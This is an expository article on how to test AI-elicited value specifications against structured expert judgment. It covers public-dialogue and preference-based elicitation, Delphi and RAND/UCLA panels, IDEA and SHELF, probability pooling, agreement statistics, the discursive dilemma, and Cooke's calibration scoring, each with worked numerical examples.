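# Testing AI-Elicited Value Specifications Against Structured Expert Judgment

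## What is being compared, and what "as good as an expert" can mean

A value specification is a written statement of how an AI system should behave or weigh one consideration against another. OpenAI has published one, the Model Spec, since 2024. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a mix of background values and explicit rules that the company uses for training, evaluation and governance. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, after Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model critiques and revises its answers against written principles. *C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical principle: "Choose the response that does not disclose any personal information". A specification can also be as small as a rubric that lists the criteria for grading an answer to a single question from a single user.

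AI systems can now draft such documents, which raises the question of whether the drafts are any good. Fields that need guidance before anyone knows the right answer, especially medicine, often use structured expert judgment, a fixed, recorded procedure for choosing experts, questioning them and combining their opinions. In the Delphi method, the best known of these procedures, experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. An obvious test of an AI's draft is to compare it with what a panel of experts would have written. Anyone running that test first has to settle what the AI produced and what would count as matching the experts.

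### Three ways an AI elicits a specification

One way is to start from what people say. For *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) asked Americans how an AI assistant should handle requests for medical advice. OpenAI's GPT-4 turned the answers with the broadest support into policy clauses. One clause of the finished policy requires the assistant to make clear that it is not a medical professional.

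A second way starts from what people choose. AI companies hold large stores of preference data, which record which of two answers to the same request a person preferred. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) infers principles that would explain those choices. A model proposes explanations for each choice, such as "select the more polite output". The algorithm groups near-duplicates and keeps one from each group. It then has a model vote on the pairs according to each remaining principle, and retains the principles that predict the most choices as a constitution. In one test the team reversed the labels on a set of human choices, so that a model without a constitution agreed with only 27 per cent of them. A constitution inferred from 65 pairs raised agreement on 65 unseen pairs to 66 per cent.

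That is a real gain from very little data, but the method describes choices, and a description can be bad advice. One of the principles that Findeis and colleagues tested favours overly long responses. It predicted about 57 per cent of the choices it applied to in two large datasets, yet no panel would put it in a guideline. Several different constitutions can also explain the same choices equally well, which is why *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) adds people's written reasons to the data.

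OpenAI tried this approach on its own Model Spec, as *Collective alignment* (2025) describes. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to value-sensitive prompts. A reasoning model then looked for places where the rankings departed from the Spec, proposed changes, and kept those that brought the Spec closer to the crowd. A researcher who did the same job by hand noticed in one conversation that the crowd would want the assistant to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated version missed. This anecdote compares the model with a single person, not a panel. The headline figure of about 80 per cent is how often people agreed with the existing Spec, not with the changes the model drafted. OpenAI did not take the final proposals back to the participants.

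The remaining way uses no outside input. In *Can AI agents make law?*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) had language models write constitutions for an imagined community of AI agents. In each session, one model played every member of a drafting assembly, including an idealist, a pragmatist and a libertarian, and the characters debated and voted. Forty sessions produced 627 clauses. One forbids any agent to use "irresistible prompt injections" (hidden instructions that hijack a model) against another agent's will, which restates the legal idea of duress in new vocabulary. Most of the clauses similarly recombine human law with technical facts about AI, as one would expect of a text drawn from training data.

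### Guidance on medical advice, from public dialogue to final vote

Konya and colleagues built the process in three months, under an OpenAI programme on democratic input, and present it as a proof of concept. It is still worth following closely because they recorded each step from the first question to the final vote.

The medical run took about two weeks, cost $12,000 and involved 1,500 people. First, 250 of them joined a collective dialogue, a moderated text discussion on a platform called Remesh. They read background material, answered open questions and voted on one another's answers. There were hundreds of answers, too many for each person to vote on, so a statistical model estimated the missing votes. The team then scored each answer for bridging agreement, which is the lowest level of agreement in any demographic group. For example, an answer endorsed by 90 per cent of Democrats and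 40 per cent of Republicans scores 40, so it ranks below an answer endorsed by 60 and 58 per cent, which scores 58.

GPT-4 summarised the top-scoring answers and drafted clauses from the summaries. For each clause, it estimated from 0 to 1 how strongly the best-matching public answer supported the clause. The pipeline multiplied that estimate by the answer's bridging agreement, so a clause about reputable medical sources, for instance, got 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. A run typically yielded 30 to 40 ranked clauses, and the human facilitators picked 7 to 15 of them.

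Experts contributed next. The draft on medical advice told the assistant to rely on "trusted sources" without specifying which ones. Doctors ranked the sources from most to least trusted: guidelines from medical societies, meta-analyses (which pool many studies), single randomised trials, observational studies and a doctor's opinion. The facilitators added this ranking as a clause. Another 250 members of the public then read the revised policy and raised concerns, the facilitators revised it again, and 1,000 more people voted.

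Support was 75 per cent for the medical policy, and 78 and 81 per cent in parallel runs on vaccine information and on wars and conflicts. In the least favourable demographic group, it was 70, 72 and 75 per cent, a good result on such divisive subjects. But the sample had a smaller share of Hispanic people than the country and was more excited about AI. And whenever the team asked participants about a policy both before and after they had gone through its clauses, support was higher afterwards. The exact percentages therefore deserve less weight than the finding that no demographic group was hostile to the policies.

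They measure acceptance. The doctors' ranking of sources drew 64 per cent support, the second-lowest of the eleven clauses in the medical policy, but that hardly shows it is a bad clause. Konya and colleagues treat representativeness and quality as separate aims, and they list the lack of any objective measure of quality among the limits of their process. The nearest thing to one was a GPT-4 check for conflicts with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. It found none, but it judged 73 to 87 per cent of the comparisons neutral, so the check was not hard to pass.

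The doctors could not have judged the policy's quality independently, because they had helped to write it. The facilitators had also found the experts through personal networks, with no fixed procedure for choosing or questioning them. A proper check needs other experts, who either write their own policy on the same question or judge this one without knowing where it came from. It also requires deciding which version of the policy to test. GPT-4 drafted the clauses, people selected among them, doctors improved them and the public amended them. To measure how well the AI did, the check should use the draft from before the doctors saw it, because a comparison that uses the final policy tests the whole process, including the doctors' work.

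### Facts and values inside one clause

Suppose a user describes a symptom and says they do not want to be told to see a doctor. Whether the assistant should tell them anyway depends on how often the symptom signals danger, which is a factual question, and on how much risk justifies overriding the user's wish, which is a value judgment.

Two experts might both believe that the symptom is dangerous in 1 case out of 200. If one would press the user whenever the risk exceeds 1 in 1,000, and the other only when it exceeds 1 in 50, they will recommend different clauses even though they agree about the medicine. A third expert might think the symptom is dangerous in 1 case out of 20 and, like the second, press only above 1 in 50. This expert would recommend the same clause as the first, so experts can agree on a clause while disagreeing about both the risk and when to interfere.

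The two components need different tests. Hospital records can show how often the symptom turned out to be dangerous, so an analyst can score experts and AI systems on how close their estimates came. Expert elicitation usually deals with questions of this kind. Morgan's *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* defines it as seeking carefully reasoned judgments about "an uncertain quantity or process". The right threshold for overriding somebody's wishes can't be looked up in records, but an analyst can ask whether an expert or AI system applies the same threshold from case to case, whether that threshold survives good objections, and whether the people affected could accept it. It is disputed whether doctors have any special authority on the threshold, as opposed to the frequency.

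*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar split for national AI constitutions. A drafting body may mark a provision as contested only if the disagreement persists after informed deliberation, is held by a constituency rather than scattered individuals, and is normative rather than a factual dispute that evidence could settle.

Sorting facts from value judgments is messier than that rule suggests, because ordinary guidance mixes them. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon et al., 2026) collected rubrics from a crowd for prompts on which people weigh values such as caution and helpfulness against each other. For a prompt about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, one criterion requires evidence from real pilot schemes, and anyone can check whether an answer includes it and whether it is accurate. Another criterion, which rests on a value judgment,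 forbids any hint that poorer people are lazy. The doctors' ranking of medical sources also mixes the two. Some kinds of study do mislead less often than others, but somebody also decided that the assistant should rank sources for the user at all. Medical guidelines contain the same mixture, so an AI that matches one may have got the medicine right, the values right, or both.

### Four readings of "as good as"

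"As good as an expert" can mean that the AI's guidance agrees with what experts would have written, that judges rate it as highly as expert guidance, or that it works as well when applied. It can also mean that the process behind the guidance is as reliable as an expert panel and would give much the same result if repeated.

A model's clause can be as good as an expert's in one sense and not in others. Suppose a panel writes that the assistant should urge anyone with new chest pain to call an ambulance, and a model independently writes the same thing. The two agree perfectly, but readers may still rate the model's version lower because only the panel gave reasons. Both versions may work badly if alarmed users stop describing their symptoms. And the same model, asked again the next day, may write that the assistant should suggest booking an appointment instead.

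Published studies contain less clear-cut versions of each split. *Agreement without approval* appears in *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence*, where three critical care physicians reviewed a model's advice on breathing support. The advice was consistent with professional guidelines in 95 per cent of cases, but the physicians agreed with it in only 65 per cent. In 6 cases they found that clinically important information was missing. The review covered only about 20 cases, so each one moves the percentages by about five points, but one or two unusual patients could not explain a gap of thirty points.

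Conversely, judges may like a text that does not closely resemble the expert version. *Evaluating the Performance of LLMs in Drafting NIH Data Management Plans* (2026) concerns the plans in which US health researchers set out how they will store and share their data. Expert raters who did not know the origin of each plan gave GPT's drafts the highest satisfaction scores and reported the fewest errors in them. Automatic measures of similarity also put GPT ahead of Llama, a rival model, but by a much smaller margin, so measuring only similarity would have missed most of the difference the experts saw.

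Kyrychenko and colleagues compared positively worded principles ("Choose the response that is most reliable") with negatively worded ones ("least unreliable"). When a model used the positive wording to pick answers, its picks were closer to those that people preferred. After training on a constitution, however, models followed the negatively worded principles better. Choosing the wording that best matched human preferences would therefore have meant choosing the one that models followed less well after training.

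Reliability is the easiest of the four to overlook because a single draft cannot show it. *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* put each of 30 patient cases to GPT-5.4 in three sessions on different days, to account for expected variation in the recommendations, and took the majority answer. This gives a steadier answer to compare with the experts, but it makes the model look better than it would to a clinic that asked only once.

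Repeating a run on one model is not enough either. In the constitutions that Ricaud and Galushko collected, each family of models had its own recurring emphasis. The theme of cognitive autonomy and expression took up 50 per cent of the clauses from Z-AI's model and 12 per cent of those from GPT-OSS. A team that reran Z-AI's model ten times might conclude that the method was stable when it had only observed the tendencies of one model. Expert panels also vary with their membership, so the fair standard is how closely two panels would match each other, which is well short of perfectly.

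### Percentage agreement, kappa and the intraclass correlation

Most of the evidence on the first reading consists of a few statistics. In an invented example, a panel and a model that follows the AI-drafted specification decide the same 100 test cases. Each case is a conversation in which the assistant must either press a reluctant user to seek care or leave the matter alone.

| | Panel: press | Panel: leave alone | Total |
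|---|---|---|---|
| **AI specification: press** | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| **AI specification: leave alone** | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| **Total** | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Percentage agreement is the share of cases in which both sides reach the same verdict, here (20 + 60) / 100 = 80 per cent. It is easy to understand but also easy to inflate, because some matches would occur even if the two sides decided without looking at the cases. Each presses in 30 per cent of cases, so by chance they would both press in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 per cent and both hold back in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 per cent, which means they would agree in 58 per cent of cases.

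Cohen's kappa removes that luck. It divides the agreement achieved beyond chance by the most that anyone could have achieved beyond chance:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected from unrelated judges, and a negative value is worse than that. The correction matters because agreement can be high even when a specification ignores every emergency. If the panel presses in only 10 cases out of 100 and the AI's specification never presses, agreement rises to 90 per cent. Expected agreement is also 90 per cent, so kappa is 0. However, when one verdict is rare, a few mismatches lower kappa sharply. If both sides press in 10 cases but coincide on only 5 of them, agreement is again 90 per cent but kappa is only 0.44, lower than in the table. Kappas from sets of cases with different mixes of verdicts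 are therefore hard to compare.

The result also depends on the choice of reference. Hitzig and colleagues checked whether people preferred the answers that their crowd-written rubrics scored higher, a test in which guessing would be right half the time. The rubrics predicted individual raters' choices correctly a little over 60 per cent of the time. Against the averaged ranking of the whole crowd, the same rubrics were right 75 to 76 per cent of the time. The averaged ranking is easier to predict because averaging cancels out individual quirks.

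*Performance of large language models in urological decision support*, a study of advice on urinary stones, shows a similar pattern. Its two expert evaluators reached kappas of only 0.28 to 0.32 with each other before they settled their differences. The models' scores then correlated at 0.86 to 0.96 with the agreed ratings. Such a high correlation with a consensus is little evidence of how firm the consensus was.

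Two judges' scores can be perfectly correlated and still differ, so agreement on a scale is usually measured with the intraclass correlation. This is the share of the total variation in scores that comes from real differences between the things being scored, rather than from differences between judges or random noise. Suppose a panel scores five clauses 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 out of ten, and an AI judge scores the same clauses 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The ordinary correlation is 1, although the two never give a clause the same score. The variance between clauses is 2.5, the variance between the judges' averages is 2, and there is no noise, so the intraclass correlation for absolute agreement is 2.5 / (2.5 + 2) ≈ 0.56. Another version, for consistency, excludes the constant gap between judges and gives 1. Consistency is enough if the only aim is to rank drafts. If a draft has to reach a fixed pass mark,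 the two-point gap can determine whether it passes, so the figure to report is 0.56.

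## How structured expert judgment is produced and combined

In those calculations, the panel gave a single verdict on each case and a single score for each clause. A panel of real experts gives several of each, and the method used to combine them can change what the panel recommends. An AI's draft may therefore match or differ from the panel's recommendation for reasons unrelated to the draft.

### What goes wrong in an ordinary committee

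The cheapest way to get expert guidance is to have a group of experts meet and write it together. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, describes the usual hazards. Junior members defer to a senior colleague and withhold what they know. A forceful speaker, or two members who think alike, can persuade the group without knowing more than the others. Groups also tend to stick to ideas that everyone will accept, which psychologists call groupthink, and end up more confident than their knowledge warrants.

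People also anchor, meaning they start from whatever number or proposal is in front of them and don't move far enough from it. O'Hagan tested this on people attending ten training courses. They judged the probability that more than 8 million people in England and Wales had given their religion as Muslim in the 2011 census, and the probability that more than 2 million had. About 90 people answered the 8 million question first, and about 90 the 2 million question. Those who started with 8 million gave higher probabilities on both questions, on average, and this pattern held across the courses with a single reversal.

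These people answered alone, but a committee that starts from somebody's draft is probably influenced in a similar way. This matters if an AI wrote the draft. Experts who read the model's clause before writing their own will move towards it, so a researcher who then measures agreement is partly comparing the model with itself.

A committee also leaves little record of how it reached its text. A clause that passed by five votes to four looks the same as one that nobody questioned, although departing from the first is much less worrying. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, call informal methods "simply unscientific". They say a structured protocol must at least use more than one expert, avoid unstructured round-table discussion and deal with questions that somebody could in principle check. The last requirement is a problem for a panel on values.

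Hanea and colleagues review research that found neither credentials nor peer recommendations correlate with how well a person judges uncertain facts. They advise recruiting a varied group instead of choosing people for their eminence.

### Delphi and the RAND/UCLA method

In Delphi, the experts don't meet. They answer alone in every round, and a coordinator keeps names out of the summaries they receive between rounds. This prevents anyone from dominating a discussion, but it also leaves the experts no chance to clear up misunderstandings. When the European Food Safety Authority first tried a version of Delphi for probabilities, it emailed the experts detailed instructions. O'Hagan reports that their answers made it clear they had either not read the instructions or not fully understood them.

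The coordinator also has to decide when to stop holding rounds. Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024) report in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* that researchers have defined consensus as anything from 51 to 80 per cent agreement. A clause that 60 per cent of a panel supports could therefore count as consensus in one study but not in another. The European Food Safety Authority's version avoids this problem by fixing the number of rounds in advance and combining the final answers with a formula.

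The RAND/UCLA appropriateness method is a relative of Delphi, named after the research institute RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles. It is for a question doctors face all the time: should a patient like this one have this procedure? Brook and Kamberg (1993), in *Appropriateness of the Use of Cardiovascular Procedures*, count a procedure as appropriate if its health benefit exceeds its health risk. A typical panel works like this:

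1. Staff review the medical literature and write a list of "indications", which are short descriptions of types of patient who might have the procedure.
2. Each panellist privately rates every indication from 1 (the risks far outweigh the benefits) to 9 (the benefits far outweigh the risks).
3. The panel meets for a day or two, looks at how the ratings are spread, discusses the differences and may reword the list.
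4. Each panellist rates every indication again, individually.
5. Staff classify each indication by the median rating and by how far the panel disagreed.

A median rating of 7 to 9 usually means appropriate, 4 to 6 uncertain and 1 to 3 inappropriate, but serious disagreement makes an indication uncertain whatever its median. With nine panellists, a common rule defines serious disagreement as at least three ratings between 1 and 3 and at least three between 7 and 9. Ratings of 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9 and 9 have a median of 8, so the procedure is appropriate. Ratings of 1, 2, 3, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 and 9 have a median of 7, but the procedure is classed as uncertain because three panellists think it does more harm than good.

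A panel's verdict can be labelled "uncertain" either because all nine panellists are unsure and choose 5, or because they are very sure but split between 1s and 9s. An AI that recommends caution agrees with the first panel but with nobody on the second, so a researcher needs the individual ratings as well as the label.

The format would carry over to a value specification with little change. The indications would become test cases, such as a user with chest pain who lives alone and has twice refused to see a doctor, and the panel would rate how appropriate it is for the assistant to urge the user again. A panel can rate a large number of cases. *Panellist Consistency in the Assessment of Medical Appropriateness* (McDonnell, Meijler and colleagues, 1996) describes a Dutch panel of heart specialists and surgeons that rated 1,126 indications in each of two rounds.

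Researchers often leave out parts of the procedure, though. *Planning and Reporting Effective Web-Based RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method Panels* (Sparks, Klamerus and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 12 studies that ran the method online and found that only 5 carried it out in full. Five gave panellists no feedback between ratings, and six either held no discussion or did not report one, so a reference attributed to a RAND/UCLA panel may in fact come from a survey.

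### IDEA and SHELF

Two newer protocols are designed to produce numerical estimates. The IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", grew out of the Australian government's need for better judgments about biosecurity. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, 2018) sets out the steps. For the clause about reluctant users, the factual question is how many of 1,000 adults who describe this symptom have a dangerous condition. Each expert privately gives a lowest plausible number, a highest plausible number and a best guess, and then says how sure they are that the truth lies within the range. The bounds come first so that the expert does not anchor on the best guess.

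Experts choose their own level of confidence in the ranges they give, so the analyst has to rescale the ranges to a common level to compare them. Suppose an expert's best guess is 20, with a range from 8 to 50, and the expert is 60 per cent sure of that range. To get an 80 per cent range, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each bound by 80/60. The lower bound becomes 20 − 12 × 80/60 = 4 and the upper bound becomes 20 + 30 × 80/60 = 60.

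The experts then see one another's ranges under code names and discuss them. A facilitator asks what could make the true figure higher or lower than people think. The discussion is meant to expose ambiguous wording and share evidence, not to reach a consensus. Afterwards, each expert privately gives a second estimate, and the analyst averages these second estimates.

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) does require the group to agree on something. O'Hagan, one of its two developers, ran a SHELF workshop in 2014 for a project commissioned by the UK Department of Health. Five experts, including an epidemiologist and a director of public health, estimated the number of long-term illnesses among people aged 85 and over in 2035. They spent the morning on training, a practice question and a dossier of the evidence. The dossier keeps all the evidence fresh in people's minds, because otherwise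 they rely on what they remember best, often their own recent work.

In the afternoon each expert wrote down a plausible range, then a median (the true value was equally likely to be above or below it), then the two quartiles, which split each half into equally likely parts. The facilitator revealed the answers only after the experts had written them all down. The experts then explained their differences and worked towards one probability distribution for the group. They don't all have to believe in the result. Soares and colleagues explain that when the experts can't agree, the facilitator asks them how a rational impartial observer would describe the group's views. A written record shows what people said at each step but doesn't identify them.

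SHELF depends on choosing the right participants. O'Hagan advises against inviting anyone who will defer to another participant, and suggests that people with very firm opinions submit their judgments in writing. This advice is sensible for forecasts but could do harm on questions of values, because a person who will not change their mind about, say, a patient's right to refuse treatment may hold the view that the others most need to answer in person.

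The designers of these two protocols did not have "should" questions in mind. Hemming and colleagues confine structured elicitation to "scientific questions (not value judgments)", and the University of Sheffield describes SHELF as a package for eliciting probability distributions for uncertain quantities. Delphi and RAND/UCLA can both handle "should" questions, since an expert can rate a recommendation as easily as a forecast, but the rating of a recommendation cannot be checked against later facts.

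A panel on an AI specification could therefore use both kinds of method. Experts could estimate the danger of the symptom with IDEA or SHELF, then rate the clause as a RAND/UCLA panel would. Better still, they could rate the same case at several stated risks, such as 1 in 1,000, 1 in 200 and 1 in 50. If two experts' ratings still differed at the same stated risk, the difference could not be due to disagreement about how dangerous the symptom is.

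### Averages and pools

Unless the experts agree on a joint answer, someone has to combine their answers with a formula. The obvious choice is the mean, which one extreme answer can badly distort. Hemming and colleagues describe a group that estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. Every expert but one gave a best guess of 0.50 or less, yet the mean was 10.16. The median, which cannot have been above 0.50, was much closer to the true figure of 0.14.

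The median limits the effect of slips and wild guesses, but it also discounts a lone expert who knows something the others don't. Hemming and colleagues prefer to ask the outlier to explain. For ranges, they average the lower bounds, the best guesses and the upper bounds separately. They concede that this simple method did worse than averaging whole probability distributions in recent studies using a database of 73 elicitations.

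Probabilities allow a further choice. Linear pooling takes the weighted average of the experts' probabilities:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Logarithmic pooling multiplies them, after raising each to the power of its weight, and then rescales the result so that the probabilities of all the outcomes add up to 1. For a yes-or-no question with two experts:

p = p₁^w₁ p₂^w₂ / [p₁^w₁ p₂^w₂ + (1 − p₁)^w₁ (1 − p₂)^w₂]

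The weights add up to 1. They can be equal, or they can reflect how well each expert did on questions with known answers.

Suppose two equally weighted experts put the chance that the symptom is dangerous at 1 in 200 (0.005) and 1 in 20 (0.05). The linear pool is (0.005 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.0275, or about 1 in 36. For the logarithmic pool, the square root of 0.005 × 0.05 is 0.0158 and the square root of 0.995 × 0.95 is 0.9722, so the result is 0.0158 / (0.0158 + 0.9722) ≈ 0.016, or about 1 in 62. If the assistant should press the user whenever the risk exceeds 1 in 50, it should press under the linear pool but not under the logarithmic pool, even though the experts' beliefs and the threshold are the same.

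Both rules are defensible. Logarithmic pooling works with ratios, so its result is roughly as many times larger than 1 in 200 as it is smaller than 1 in 20. It also gives every expert a veto, because if one of them says the probability is zero, the pool is zero, however confident the others are. Linear pooling gives no expert a veto, but its result depends on whether the probabilities are updated on new evidence before or after pooling. Suppose a test result is ten times as likely if the symptom is dangerous as if it is not. If both experts update their probabilities before the analyst pools them, the linear pool is 19.6 per cent. If the analyst pools first and then updates, it is 22.0 per cent. The logarithmic pool is 14.0 per cent either way.

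Logarithmic pooling has a drawback too, because its result can depend on how the analyst divides outcomes into categories. Suppose one expert gives a 40 per cent chance of a heart problem, 10 per cent of a lung problem and 50 per cent of neither, while a colleague swaps the first two figures. Both put the chance of a heart or lung problem at 50 per cent, and so does the linear pool. The logarithmic pool also gives 50 per cent if the analyst treats the two problems as one category, but 44 per cent if the analyst pools all three categories and then adds heart and lung. O'Hagan cites a result by the statistician Simon French that no fixed pooling rule can satisfy two reasonable demands for consistency at once. An analyst should choose the rule before seeing the AI's answer, because a rule chosen afterwards could decide the result of the comparison.

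O'Hagan also asks whose belief a pooled probability represents. No expert in the example thinks the risk is 1 in 36. This is tolerable for a single number because someone could at least believe it, but votes on connected statements can produce a combined view that no consistent person could hold.

### When majorities contradict themselves

Suppose three experts agree that the assistant should press a reluctant user if and only if the danger is serious enough and pressing is likely to work. They vote as follows.

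| | Danger serious enough? | Pressing likely to work? | Should the assistant press? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert A** | yes | yes | yes |
| **Expert B** | yes | no | no |
| **Expert C** | no | yes | no |
| **Majority** | yes | yes | no |

Each expert is consistent, but the majority holds that the danger is serious enough, that pressing is likely to work, that the assistant must press if both are true, and that it should not press. A specification containing all four statements contradicts itself. Legal scholars first noticed this pattern in courts with several judges, and philosophers call it the discursive dilemma.

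*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) proves that no voting rule can avoid this problem while meeting three modest conditions. The rule must accept any combination of views, provided each person's own views are rational. It must treat all the people alike. It must also treat all the statements alike, so that if exactly the same people accept two statements, the group accepts both or neither. When two or more people vote on two statements, their conjunction and the denial of that conjunction, every rule that meets these conditions will sometimes produce a set of group views that is not rational. A set of views is rational here if it takes a position on every statement, never accepts both a statement and its denial, and accepts whatever follows from the statements it accepts.

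In practice, groups give up one of the conditions. They can vote only on the premises and let the conclusion follow, so in the table the assistant presses. This keeps the panel's verdicts consistent with its reasons, but it can produce a verdict that every member rejects. List and Pettit imagine three employees deciding whether to forgo a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each would agree only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each doubts a different one of these premises, so every premise passes by two votes to one, and the group approves a sacrifice that all three oppose.

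The members also have to agree on what counts as a premise. An expert who is certain that assistants should not nag people may reason backwards and conclude that a given danger can't be serious enough to justify nagging.

If the panel votes only on the conclusion, the assistant leaves the user alone, as two of the three experts want. But those two have different reasons. B thinks pressing would fail and C thinks the danger is small, so the vote gives no guidance for a case in which the danger is greater. This is a serious problem for a specification, which has to cover conversations that no expert has seen. It is also harder to compare the panel with an AI, because whether a draft with the instruction "press" agrees with the panel depends on which of the two procedures is used.

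Other ways to avoid contradictions also have drawbacks. The group can let a chair decide, but then it no longer treats members alike. Or it can adopt only statements with very broad support. List and Pettit report that contradictions cannot arise if each of *k* statements needs the support of more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the voters. With the three statements in the table, that means more than two thirds, and the panel would adopt nothing. With eleven connected clauses, the number in the medical policy that Konya and colleagues drafted with GPT-4, the threshold would be about 91 per cent, whereas the doctors' ranking of sources in that policy got 64 per cent.

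The theorem shows that contradictions are possible, but not how often they occur. McDonnell and colleagues found that individual members of the Dutch heart panel were slightly inconsistent in their ratings, while the panel as a whole was very consistent. Heart patients may be a favourable case, since many indications differ mainly in severity. List and Pettit show that majority voting by an odd number of people stays coherent if the voters can be ordered in a line so that, for every statement, everyone in favour is on one side and everyone against is on the other. The majority view is then the view of the person in the middle. Such an ordering is less likely to exist for questions that weigh privacy against safety and honesty against kindness.

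### Better judgment or conformity

Discussion might bring experts' answers into line, and agreement does tend to grow when panellists see one another's answers. The Dutch panellists agreed more in the second round than in the first. Most classifications stayed the same, but a significant number moved from equivocal to definite. McDonnell and colleagues take this as a sign that panellists used the method logically, but conformity could also explain it. Panellists who were unsure may have learned something from their colleagues, or may just have joined the larger group. Without known answers to the 1,126 questions, it is impossible to tell from the ratings which happened.

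Evidence from questions with known answers is more encouraging. After the starfish experts had talked, only three of them changed their estimates, including the one with the extreme guess. The mean fell from 10.16 to 0.32, close to the true value of 0.14. This example comes from a guide written to promote the method, and most of the gain came from correcting an outlier. But Hanea and colleagues report a similar pattern in several sets of IDEA data, where experts stuck closely to their first answers and moved only when they heard a good reason. In experiments, discussion usually improved the group's estimate and sometimes the individual ones. If the experts were simply conforming, most would shift towards the middle whether or not anyone had made a good argument.

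There is less evidence for consensus itself. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) compared ways of combining experts' judgments for a clinical trial. Hanea and colleagues report that the agreed SHELF judgment was better than any of the experts' initial estimates, but note that there were only three experts. They know of no experiment large enough to show which protocol works best. O'Hagan's explanation is that such an experiment would need many genuine experts, randomly assigned to different protocols, and a good supply of questions in their field whose answers later became known.

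Consensus can also overstate certainty. Soares and colleagues warn that methods that push for agreement can artificially narrow the final range of opinion. If ten experts start far apart and converge because two of them argued well, their final ratings are not ten independent pieces of evidence. An AI rating outside the final range may still be well within the range of the experts' initial ratings.

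On questions of value, no later measurement can show who was right, so the reasons people give for changing their minds are the best evidence available. A panellist who raises a rating from 3 to 7 after hearing about patients who died because nobody pressed them has learned something relevant, unlike one who makes the same change after seeing that the median was 7. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs the private ratings from before and after the discussion and a record of why each person changed theirs. The researcher can then compare an AI's draft with both rounds and check whether it addresses the arguments that changed people's minds.

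## Calibration: scoring experts on questions with known answers

On factual questions, a researcher may eventually be able to use records to check whose estimate came closest, instead of relying on the reasons people give for changing their minds. Doctors usually need guidance before those records exist, but an analyst can ask the same expert calibration questions, which are other questions from the field whose answers the analyst already has or will soon get. Things that well-calibrated experts call 90 per cent likely happen about 90 per cent of the time.

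### Reputation and accuracy

Experts need to be tested because their reputations don't show who judges best. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) had members of expert panels rate one another. The ratings mostly followed the usual signs of status. In the first workshop, they correlated at 0.55 with years of experience and at 0.56 with qualifications. But Colson and Cooke (2018) report in *Expert Elicitation* that the ratings did not correlate with how well the experts performed. Weighting experts by how often other scientists cite them does no better, and can produce combined judgments whose accuracy Colson and Cooke call "unacceptably low".

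Credentials are of some use. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (2018) scored 76 people on forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef. Those who had published at least one technical report or paper gave somewhat better-calibrated ranges, by the equivalent of about two questions in thirteen. Title, age, employer and previous advisory work made no clear difference.

Most experts do surprisingly badly. Colson and Cooke looked at 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015, in which specialists answered questions from their own fields. Only 87 of the 320 experts passed a conventional statistical test of whether their stated probabilities fitted the facts. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, extended the count to 49 studies, in which 133 of 516 experts passed. Most studies still had at least one expert who passed,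 so these experts are worth looking for, but academic titles won't identify them.

### Cooke's classical model

The test is part of the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s. The model is the best-known form of performance weighting, which gives experts more or less influence according to their scores on calibration questions. Cooke (2016) sets out the formulas in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*.

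Each expert answers a set of calibration questions, often about ten, as well as the target questions that the study is really about. For every question they state three numbers: a 5th percentile, which they think the true value has a 5 per cent chance of falling below, a median and a 95th percentile. The three numbers divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert's probabilities are right, the true values should fall into the bins in these shares over many questions:

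p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)

The analyst counts the shares that actually occurred, s, and measures how far they are from p with a quantity called relative information:

I(s, p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

This is zero if the shares match and grows as they diverge. If the expert's probabilities are right and the N questions are independent, 2N × I roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. There are three because the four shares must add up to 1, so any three determine the fourth. The statistical accuracy score is the probability that a variable with this distribution would be at least as large as the expert's value of 2N × I. A score near 1 means that the shares fit the expert's probabilities well, and a score near 0 means that such a large mismatch would be unlikely if those probabilities were right.

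Suppose an expert answers ten questions. The true value is below the 5th percentile twice, in each of the middle bins three times, and above the 95th percentile twice. The shares are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, so:

I = 0.2 ln 4 + 0.3 ln(2/3) + 0.3 ln(2/3) + 0.2 ln 4 ≈ 0.311

2 × 10 × 0.311 ≈ 6.22, which gives a score of about 0.10

An expert whose probabilities were right would do this badly about one time in ten. With twenty questions and the same shares, the statistic doubles to 12.45 and the score falls to about 0.006.

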